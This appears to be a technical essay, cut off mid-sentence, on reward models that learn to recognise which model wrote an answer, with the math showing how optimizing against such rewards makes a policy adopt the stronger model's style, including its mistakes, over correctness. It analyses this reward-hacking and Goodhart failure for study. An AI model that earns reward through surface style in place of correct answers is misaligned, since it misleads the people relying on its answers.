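# Source-Model Identity as a Quality Signal in Reward Models, and How Optimization Breaks It

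## How answers from different models are used to train a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores late in training, when a language model already writes fluently and has to learn which of its possible answers people prefer. A program can often check answers to arithmetic or coding problems. For most other requests, such as explaining a contract or planning a week of meals, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers rely on comparisons between answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this preference data a proxy signal, meaning that it stands in for a goal that nobody can state exactly.

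The comparisons often pair an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. The stronger model's answer usually wins, so a reward model can do well on such data by recognizing which model wrote each answer. How much harm this does depends on how developers collect the data and use the reward.

### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as preferred. The label may come from a person or from a second language model acting as a judge.

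To turn such comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) that follows for a single pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

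Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in favor of $y_w$ gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer much higher than the rejected one.

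The formula does not include the reason for a preference. The reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, whether that feature is sound reasoning or a habit of opening with "Certainly!". The model also has to compress helpfulness, honesty and much else into a single number, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out, so a high score does not show which feature produced it.

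### From a score to a trained policy

The language model that developers train to raise the reward goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

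The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy's starting point. The KL divergence measures this distance by averaging, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable outside that range.

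A smaller $\beta$ allows more optimization. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

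Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any policy one can work out the reward that would make it optimal, which is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and what remains is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

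Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the policy has its own implicit reward, it can also learn any regularity in the labels that a reward model could.

### Labels that follow the source

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, one model writes both answers and people compare them, so knowing which model wrote an answer does not help predict which answer people will choose. However, developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, several of which mix answers from different models.

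A source label marks an answer as preferred or rejected based only on which model wrote it, and the model whose answers always win is the strong source. The plainest example is Intel's Orca DPO pairs dataset. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled preferred and the answer from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model is labeled rejected. Nobody compared the two answers before labeling them. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* gives the size as 12,859 pairs and lists GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4 on the preferred side. Intel used the pairs to train *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO. Argilla later had GPT-4-turbo judge the pairs, which reversed about 2,000 of the labels and turned about 4,000 pairs into ties.

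Source labels are cheap, which explains much of their appeal. In Tülu 3, an open training recipe, GPT-4o scored answers from many models at a cost of about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from this recipe but removed the GPT-4o judge. In one version, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer, and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected one. They concede that the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, but rely on the larger model's answers being better on average.

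The Allen Institute for AI then used the method at scale. For its reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of 200,000 prompts with preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The developers chose this method partly because of cost and partly because too few open models wrote out their reasoning to make up a varied pool. They removed preferred answers that mentioned other AI developers but left the rejected answers unfiltered, so a sentence in which a Qwen model introduces itself could remain only in the rejected answers. Such a sentence would be a source cue, meaning any feature of an answer that shows which model wrote it. Published results of training on source labels range from clear gains to losses.

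### Labels from a judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also mixes answers from different models, but a judge labels them. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ran from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, answered each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the widely used version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring answer, whichever model wrote it, with a random pick from the other three, which becomes the rejected answer.

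Knowing which model wrote an answer can still help predict the label here, since stronger models tend to win more often. To counter this, Cui and colleagues picked models of several sizes within the same family, so that the family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared training on three subsets of UltraFeedback, with answers from only the highest-scoring, the middle or the lowest-scoring models, and found that overall performance hardly differed. This suggests that the judging matters more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers.

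Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference between the two kinds of dataset in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If the strong model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the weaker model in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, will pick the preferred answer 70% of the time. In general, the rule's accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not make the cue less predictive, because the difference in rates stays the same. When a judge compares answers from a pool of models, the habit appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the label less well. It stops predicting the label only if it is unrelated to quality across the whole pool. If better models also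 write longer answers, for example, length still predicts the label.

Real datasets show the effect, though unevenly. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen 3 4B with Qwen 3 0.6B, the preferred answer was the longer one in about 82% of pairs, against 55% in a judge-labeled dataset with many contributing models. For pairs from the OLMo 2 family it was the longer one less than half the time, so length is not a universal giveaway. Formatting can do the same job. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only features such as bold type and hash marks reached an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one; guessing gives 50%.)

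Answers also carry subtler signs of their source model than formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written an answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four open models, accuracy stayed above 91% even when the prompts demanded short answers or plain text. Accuracy was lower among four sizes of Qwen2.5, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing.

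Their classifier is a language model with an extra output layer, as is a typical reward model, so a reward model could also learn to identify which model wrote an answer. A reward model that fit the source labels perfectly would measure the density ratio, which is how much more likely an answer is under the strong model than under the other model.

### Style and substance

Asked how many minutes there are in a week, one model might answer only, "10,080, since a day has 1,440." Another might open with a friendly sentence, set out the multiplication in numbered steps under a heading, and give 10,800 in bold. The second answer looks like the work of a leading chatbot, but it is wrong. Swapping the two numbers would make the second answer the correct one without changing how either answer looks.

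Style here means the features of an answer that can change without affecting its correctness or usefulness, such as layout, tone and length. Substance means the features that make the answer good for its reader, such as correctness, completeness and safety. Curci and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between features a policy should learn to prefer and features it should be indifferent to.

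However, the same feature can be style for one prompt and substance for another. Numbered steps help a reader assemble a wardrobe, and a table helps a reader compare phone contracts, so the layout is part of what makes these answers useful. An extra paragraph may be padding, or it may contain the one exception that applies to the reader's case. An experiment that counts all formatting as style will therefore overstate the problem somewhat.

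### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Today this is usually phrased as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". If a ministry pays hospitals for short waiting times, for example, a hospital can improve its figures by having a nurse greet each patient at the door, even though patients don't see a doctor any sooner. In a Goodhart failure, a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it under optimization. Reward models can fail this way at two points. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes their accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model only approximates the preference data, and the data capture only part of what people want. According to the same lecture, RLHF had a reputation around 2023 as "just style transfer", a method that changes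 how answers look but not what the model knows. That description would fit a policy that earned its reward through source cues alone.

In a fixed set of answers, the strong source's style and correctness come from the same model, so the style can serve as a sign of correctness. A policy in training is a different model, and it may acquire the style much more easily than the correctness. Is the identity of the model that wrote an answer good evidence of the answer's quality, and if so, does it remain good evidence when a policy is trained on it?

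## When knowing who wrote an answer is evidence of its quality

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and each question has one right answer. The strong model is correct 80% of the time and the weak model 40%. The strong model uses a style S, such as numbered steps with the result in bold, in 90% of its answers, and the weak model uses it in 10%. Within each model, style and correctness are independent, so the strong model is as likely to use S when it is wrong as when it is right. Each model contributes half of the answers. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate exactly what a judge can learn from knowing which model wrote an answer.

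In a pool of 1,000 answers, the counts come out as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong source, in style S | 360 | 90 |
| Strong source, without S | 40 | 10 |
| Weak source, in style S | 20 | 30 |
| Weak source, without S | 180 | 270 |

Of the 500 answers in style S, 380 are correct, so an answer in style S is correct with probability 0.76. An answer without S is correct with probability 220/500, or 0.44. A judge who cannot solve the questions and sees only the layout has a good reason to prefer answers in style S.

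Bayes' theorem gives the same result in two steps. An answer in style S comes from the strong source with probability 0.9, and the source then determines how likely the answer is to be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76$$

Style S is informative only because it indicates the source. Among the strong source's answers, 80% are correct with S (360 of 450) and 80% are correct without it (40 of 50).

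The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the same structure in human testimony in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears a guru assert something and then hears a follower agree. If the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, the two probabilities cancel in Bayes' theorem and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Style S reflects the strong source in the same way, since it is just as likely to appear when the source is wrong as when it is right.

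### Choosing between two answers

If a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly, a weak model answers 40% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the strong model is right on a given question with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Only the weak model is right with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, a judge who always chooses the strong model is therefore right in 0.48/0.56, or 85.7%, of cases.

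A judge who sees only style can treat S like the bullet points in Curci and colleagues' example, choosing the answer that has it and guessing when both or neither do. This rule picks the strong source's answer 90% of the time, so it is right in 78.6% of the pairs.

Within-source accuracy, meaning how often a judge picks the better of two answers by the same model, is 50% for both rules, which is no better than chance. The source rule has no basis for choosing between such answers. The style rule may still favor one, but S is unrelated to correctness within a model.

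The accuracy of either rule thus depends on which pairs are in the test set. If both answers are drawn at random from the pool, they have the same author in half of all pairs. Among the randomly drawn pairs with exactly one correct answer, the source rule is right 71% of the time and the style rule 67%. Both rules score highest on a test set that contains only strong-weak pairs.

### Screening off

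A judge who can check an answer perfectly doesn't need to know which model wrote it. Correct arithmetic, for example, is correct regardless of its source. In probability, one fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains the idea with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it runs. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and also knowing that it is night doesn't change it, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

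The essay treats an expert's authority in the same way. A famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener reasonably gives the geologist's claim 90% and the boy's 10%. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, and the references check out. Most of the geologist's advantage disappears. Equal credentials do not have the same leveling effect on a good argument and a bad one. Authority is evidence that good arguments exist, so it has little left to add once the listener has seen the arguments:

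$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument}, \text{expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

The equation holds only if the listener knows enough to follow the argument, since otherwise the technical details merely sound impressive. Yudkowsky also concedes that in practice authority always carries at least a little weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Answers from language models also leave things out. A program that confirms the final number in an answer about drug dosage does not check whether the answer mentions a dangerous interaction, and a stronger model may be more likely to mention it.

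In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience that can follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that people tend to rely too much on authority when they can partly evaluate the arguments. They disagree about how much weight a judge with some insight, but not much, should give to authority.

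### A checker that is right 70% of the time

Suppose a judge has a checker, such as a person with a little training or a second model, that passes 70% of correct answers and flags 70% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Before the check, these odds are 4 for the strong source's answers and 2/3 for the weak source's. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and a flag by 0.3/0.7.

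A strong-source answer that the checker flags as wrong still has odds of 1.71 of being correct, or a probability of 0.63. A weak-source answer that passes has odds of 1.56, or a probability of 0.61. The judge should therefore slightly prefer the strong-source answer, even though it failed the check. A judge who ignored the source here would make more mistakes.

The conclusion depends on how good the checker is. The last two columns of the table cover pairs with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, where exactly one is correct. Choosing by source alone picks the correct answer in 85.7% of these pairs.

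| Checker is right | Strong-source answer, flagged: chance it is correct | Weak-source answer, passed: chance it is correct | Accuracy on pairs, checker alone | Accuracy on pairs, checker and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 60% | 85.7% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 70% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 80% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.93 | 95% | 98.4% |

When comparing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, a rational judge lets the checker overrule the source only if the checker is right more than about 71% of the time. Above that threshold, the judge follows the checker whenever it passes one answer and flags the other, and uses the source to decide the remaining pairs. This tie-breaker helps even when the checker is right 95% of the time.

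When both answers come from the same model, the source rule is right only 50% of the time, while the 70% checker is still right 70% of the time. Training a judge only on strong-weak pairs would do little to teach it to check answers, since checking would hardly ever change its verdict on those pairs.

The judge also has to know how reliable the checker is. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that audiences who watch a popular crank debate an expert tend to overestimate how well they understand the arguments, and that one flaw they miss can invalidate an entire case. Suppose the checker is right 60% of the time, but the judge trusts it whenever it gives the two answers different verdicts and otherwise goes by the source. The judge's accuracy on strong-weak pairs drops to 77.1%, well below its accuracy using the source alone.

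Style deserves less weight than the source itself. If the judge knows only whether an answer uses S, an S answer that the 70% checker flags is correct with probability 0.58, and an answer without S that passes is correct with probability 0.65, so the judge should prefer the answer that passes. However, a reward model reads the whole answer, which usually reveals its source, so it is closer to a judge who knows the source.

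These figures describe an ideal judge, but a trained network may rely more on an easily extracted cue than that judge would. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Some reliance on a shortcut is optimal when it is correlated with the feature that matters, so the paper defines bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. In the paper's synthetic data, the main feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but networks could come to rely more on a less predictive shortcut when it was made much easier to extract. Linear models had almost none of this bias, one hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. An image classifier also relied more on the color of a large circle than on that of a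 smaller square, even though the square's color predicted the label better.

Reward models plausibly have the same bias, since bold type is easier to detect than an error partway through a calculation. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that model identity was the strongest determinant of their reward models' behavior on a dataset with answers from 21 models. This alone does not show that the reward models relied too much on identity, since they tended to favor the same models people did.

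### Judging one case by its group

Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s under the name of statistical discrimination. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as using a person's observable characteristics as a proxy for relevant ones that cannot be observed. Their standard case is an employer who sees a job applicant's group and an imperfect test score, but not the applicant's skill. The theory models an employer who cares only about productivity and has no hostility toward any group.

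Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model that Edmund Phelps had proposed in 1972. A worker has true skill $q$, the average skill in the worker's group is $a$, and the test score is $y = q + u$, where $u$ is random error. If skill and error follow normal distributions, the employer's best estimate of the worker's skill is

$$\hat q = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,y, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

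The weight $\gamma$ is the reliability of the test. It equals one when the test is perfect, so the employer ignores the group average, which is another form of screening off. If the test is useless, $\gamma$ is zero and the employer can use only the group average.

The same formula works when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose the strong source averages 80 points out of 100 and the weak source averages 40, and a grader gives an answer from each a score of 60. If the grader's reliability is 0.5, the best estimates are 70 for the strong source's answer and 50 for the weak source's. If the reliability is 0.9, they are 62 and 58.

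One objection is that a cue that is accurate on average still misjudges exceptions. In the running example, a judge who always chooses the strong source errs in 14.3% of the strong-weak pairs with one correct answer, namely every pair in which the weak source is right. The economist Lester Thurow built this objection into his definition of statistical discrimination, which he said occurs whenever someone judges an individual by the group's average characteristics instead of the individual's own.

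Aigner and Cain reply that this definition means little unless it specifies whether the group averages are correct, and whether a test score counts as the individual's "own" characteristic or as membership of the group of people with that score. Anyone who relies on an imperfect indicator will misjudge somebody. For example, an employer who offers all college graduates the same wage underpays the best of them, but doesn't necessarily treat graduates as a group unfairly.

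Their reply works better for answers than for people, because an answer has no claim to fair treatment. A job applicant does, and accuracy on average may not satisfy it. But judging by source can still hurt the answer's reader. A judge is most useful when the usually better source is wrong, and a judge who relies only on source never catches those cases.

Legal scholars have made the objection more precise. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a case in which a bus causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically hold the company liable in the first version but not in the second, although the probability is the same. Enoch and colleagues attribute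 the difference to what they call sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares would have been the same.

A verdict based on the source has the same defect as one based on market share. The judge would have accepted the strong source's answer even if it had been wrong, whereas the 70% checker would probably have flagged the error.

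However, Enoch and colleagues do not value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they think throwing out good statistical evidence reduces accuracy. By this reasoning, someone who only has to sort a fixed set of answers should consider which model wrote each one.

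### Where the inference breaks

A judge has reason to rely on an answer's source only if it can't fully assess the answer itself. Inferring quality from the source also requires a real quality gap between the models on that kind of prompt, the same mix of models in use as in training, and answers whose style was not chosen to win the comparison.

The quality gap may reverse on some prompts. For example, on riddles that closely resemble famous ones but differ in one detail, the strong source might recite the well-known solution and be right only 50% of the time, while the weak source works from the text and is right 70% of the time. On pairs with one correct answer, always choosing the strong source would then be right 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. Style S would also become evidence of lower quality, since a riddle answer in that style would be correct with probability 0.52,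 compared with 0.68 for one without it.

An overall score can hide this. If riddles make up 10% of the prompts and the original numbers hold for the rest, the source rule is still right in 80.7% of all pairs with one correct answer. A judge who kept a separate record for riddles would reverse the rule there and be right 70% of the time. But a judge can't build that record from source labels, because they mark the strong source as the winner on riddles too. Phelps's model assumes that employers know the true group averages. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that competition drives out employers who persistently get the averages wrong, unless all employers make the same mistake, but no similar process corrects labels that nobody checks.

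*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between experts who disagree, assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. Novices can rarely do the first well, so Goldman looks for evidence of reliability and suggests that past track records may be the best kind. A novice cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check the prediction. Developers can build a similar track record for each model from problems with known answers and use it to estimate the averages. But they need reward models mainly for prompts without known answers, where the quality gap might be smaller or reversed, so they have to measure how often the stronger model's answer is better.

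A change in the mix of models affects style as a cue to quality more than it affects source identity. If the strong source writes only 10% of the answers instead of half, its answers are still correct 80% of the time, so a judge who knows the source can rate answers as before. But half of the answers in style S now come from the weak source, so the probability that an S answer is correct falls from 0.76 to 0.60. Adding a new model can cause a larger error. If a third model uses S in 90% of its answers and is correct 40% of the time, a judge who learned the style cue from the original pool will rate most of its answers at 0.76, nearly twice their true rate. If a single model writes all the answers, as a policy does during reinforcement learning, knowing the source doesn't help a judge choose among them.

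The remaining condition is that sources don't change how they write to suit the judge. If the weak source starts using S in 90% of its answers, as the strong source does, its accuracy doesn't improve, but S is no longer evidence of quality because an answer is correct with probability 0.60 whether or not it uses S. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can likewise seem better informed because of their polish, which is not a true sign of expertise. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that demeanor is an especially poor guide when people can earn a lot by having the right one.

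Economists distinguish these two situations. According to Fang and Moro, Phelps takes the difference between groups as given, while Kenneth Arrow, writing in 1973, derives it from employers' beliefs. Arrow assumes that employers can see a worker's group for free, must pay to find out the worker's true productivity, and already hold some belief about each group. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers' low expectation becomes accurate. A judge of answers meets the same three conditions, since style is visible at a glance and correctness takes work to establish. But when authors can easily copy the favored style, the judge's belief about S becomes false.

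Both cases depend on what the author gains by doing better work. In a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz that Fang and Moro describe, workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and the best amount is proportional to $\gamma$, the weight employers put on the test. If employers ignored the test and paid everyone the group average, workers would gain nothing by investing.

Enoch and colleagues give the same reason for courts to distrust statistical evidence despite its accuracy. Their example is a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If a court will convict anyone in the crowd on that figure alone, a person at the gate has no legal reason to buy a ticket, because the verdict will be the same either way. The answers in a fixed set can no longer change, so judging them by their source does not weaken any incentive to improve them. But when an author can still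 change the answer and the judge goes by style, correcting a mistake does not change the judge's estimate, while adding numbered steps and bold type raises it from 0.44 to 0.76. Training a policy on that estimate therefore rewards it for adopting S but not for correcting its mistakes.

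## What optimizing against a source cue does in theory

Suppose a developer trains the weak model from the running example on a reward learned from source labels. Before training, the weak model is right 40% of the time and uses style S in 10% of its answers. The strong source, which wrote every preferred answer, is right 80% of the time and uses S in 90%. The result of training depends on what the reward model learns from the labels and how hard training optimizes that reward. In the ideal case, the learned reward and the trained policy both have exact solutions.

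### The ideal score is a density ratio

Let $T(y)$ be the probability that the strong source gives the answer $y$ to a prompt, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the weak source does. A training pair can contain any two answers $a$ and $b$ in two ways. With probability $T(a)Q(b)$, the strong source wrote $a$ and the weak source wrote $b$, so $a$ is labeled the better answer. With probability $T(b)Q(a)$, the sources are swapped and $b$ is labeled the better answer.

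The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ equals the share of these pairs in which the label favors $a$:

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{T(a)\,Q(b)}{T(a)\,Q(b)+T(b)\,Q(a)}$$

The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are therefore $T(a)Q(b)$ to $T(b)Q(a)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(a)-r(b) = \log\frac{T(a)}{Q(a)} - \log\frac{T(b)}{Q(b)}$$

One function meets this condition for every pair at once:

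$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{T(y)}{Q(y)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, assuming a finite set of possible answers, each of which both models have some chance of producing, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

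Under this derivation, an answer scores well if the strong source writes it much more often than the weak source does, whatever the reason. Quality affects the score only because the strong source writes good answers more often.

The running example has four kinds of answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the rates hold for every prompt and the two models differ only in how often they produce each kind.

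| Answer | Strong source | Weak source | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in style S | 72% | 4% | 18 | 2.89 |
| Wrong, in style S | 18% | 6% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Correct, without S | 8% | 36% | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Wrong, without S | 2% | 54% | 0.04 | −3.30 |

Style and correctness are independent within each model, so the score is a sum of two parts. Using S adds 4.39 points and being correct adds 1.79. A wrong answer in the strong source's style therefore scores 1.10, while a right answer in the weak source's style scores −1.50. This ranking is consistent with the training labels, which favor the wrong answer 93% of the time when a pair sets a wrong answer with S against a right answer without it.

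The two gaps measure how well each feature identifies the source, not how much it matters to a reader. They also depend on the choice of weak source. If the weak source used S in 90% of its answers too, style would add nothing to the score, and correctness would still add 1.79. Ma and colleagues give a small example of this dependence. A strong model gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time. A second model has the opposite rates, which puts the two kinds 2.77 points apart. If the second model's rates change to 35% and 65%, the gap falls to 2.01, although the strong model hasn't changed.

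### The policy that earns the most from this score

As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The proof is short. Call that policy $\pi^*$ and let $Z$ be the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. For any policy $\pi$, the training objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

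The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Inserting the ideal score gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{T(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the policy starts as the weak source, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $Q$. At $\beta = 1$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Q$ cancel and the policy becomes $T$. It acquires the strong source's style, correctness and mistakes.

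*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) writes the same optimum in logarithms, which makes the effect of other values of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$\log \pi^* = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log T + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)\log Q - \log Z$$

At $\beta = 2$ the policy lies halfway between the two sources on this scale. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weight on the strong source is 2 and the weight on the weak source is −1, so the policy goes past the strong source, away from the weak one.

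*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) inverts the formula, as DPO does, and treats any reward as a log ratio between some target policy and the starting policy. On this view every reward model is a "policy discriminator", including one trained on careful human judgments. A reward that amounts to recognizing a source therefore works if the source is worth copying and the reward model captures the whole ratio.

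Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, allows a fairly clean check of the formula. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) serve as feedback. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the KL-penalized objective with the log ratio as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Since the teacher's probabilities are available, no reward model has to estimate the ratio. In the paper's first test, the teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which had raised its average score on four competition benchmarks from 15.4 to 46.0. After distillation at $\beta = 1$, the student scored 46.5 and its answers were about as long as the teacher's. With larger values of $\beta$, both accuracy and length were between those of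 the original student and the teacher, as the formula predicts.

### Going past the strong source

In the running example, optimization multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $6^{1/\beta}$, starting from 2 to 3, and the odds of style S by $81^{1/\beta}$, starting from 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy would be correct 96% of the time, above the strong source's 80%, and would use S in 99.9% of its answers.

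A small $\beta$ amplifies every difference between the sources, whether or not it is an improvement. On the altered riddles described earlier, the strong source is right 50% of the time and the weak source 70%. A policy that starts as the weak source would fall to 50% at $\beta = 1$ and to 30% at $\beta = 0.5$, which is worse than either source.

In actual training, only a little of this extrapolation helps. Yang and colleagues reached 48.0 on the mathematics benchmarks at $\beta = 0.8$, two points above the teacher. At about 0.67, training could become unstable and performance could drop. They suggest that the policy was exploiting tokens whose ratio was biased far too high, and they observed that answers kept growing longer. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) ran the same method in *D²-OPD* with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The average score on three mathematics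 benchmarks was 26.1 at $\beta = 1$, rose to 32.1 at 0.8, and fell to 23.3 at 0.5, where the running example predicts 96% correct.

The policy can also overshoot at $\beta = 1$ if it does not start out as the weak source. In Intel's dataset, for example, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected answers, but Intel trained a different model on the pairs. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts with S in half of its answers and is right half of the time would end up using S in 98.8% of its answers, compared with the strong source's 90%. A policy that already used S in 90% of its answers would go to 99.9%, because the reward for S is still based on the full gap between the two sources, even though this policy already uses S as often as the strong source does. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers would shrink the reward for S.

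The choice of the second model in the ratio matters for the same reason. When distilling into a smaller student, Yang and colleagues got better results in mathematics and programming by replacing the student in the ratio with the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning. The ratio between two versions of one model reflects what training changed, while the ratio between a large model and a small one also reflects differences in their knowledge and capacity.

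### When the reward sees only style

If the reward model can detect S but cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the best score it can learn is the log ratio of the style rates alone, which is 2.20 for an answer in style S and −2.20 for any other. Correct and wrong answers in style S then get the same boost.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out what follows from the closed-form optimum in such a case: two answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds. If correct S answers were two-thirds as common as wrong S answers before training, they still are afterwards. For each style,

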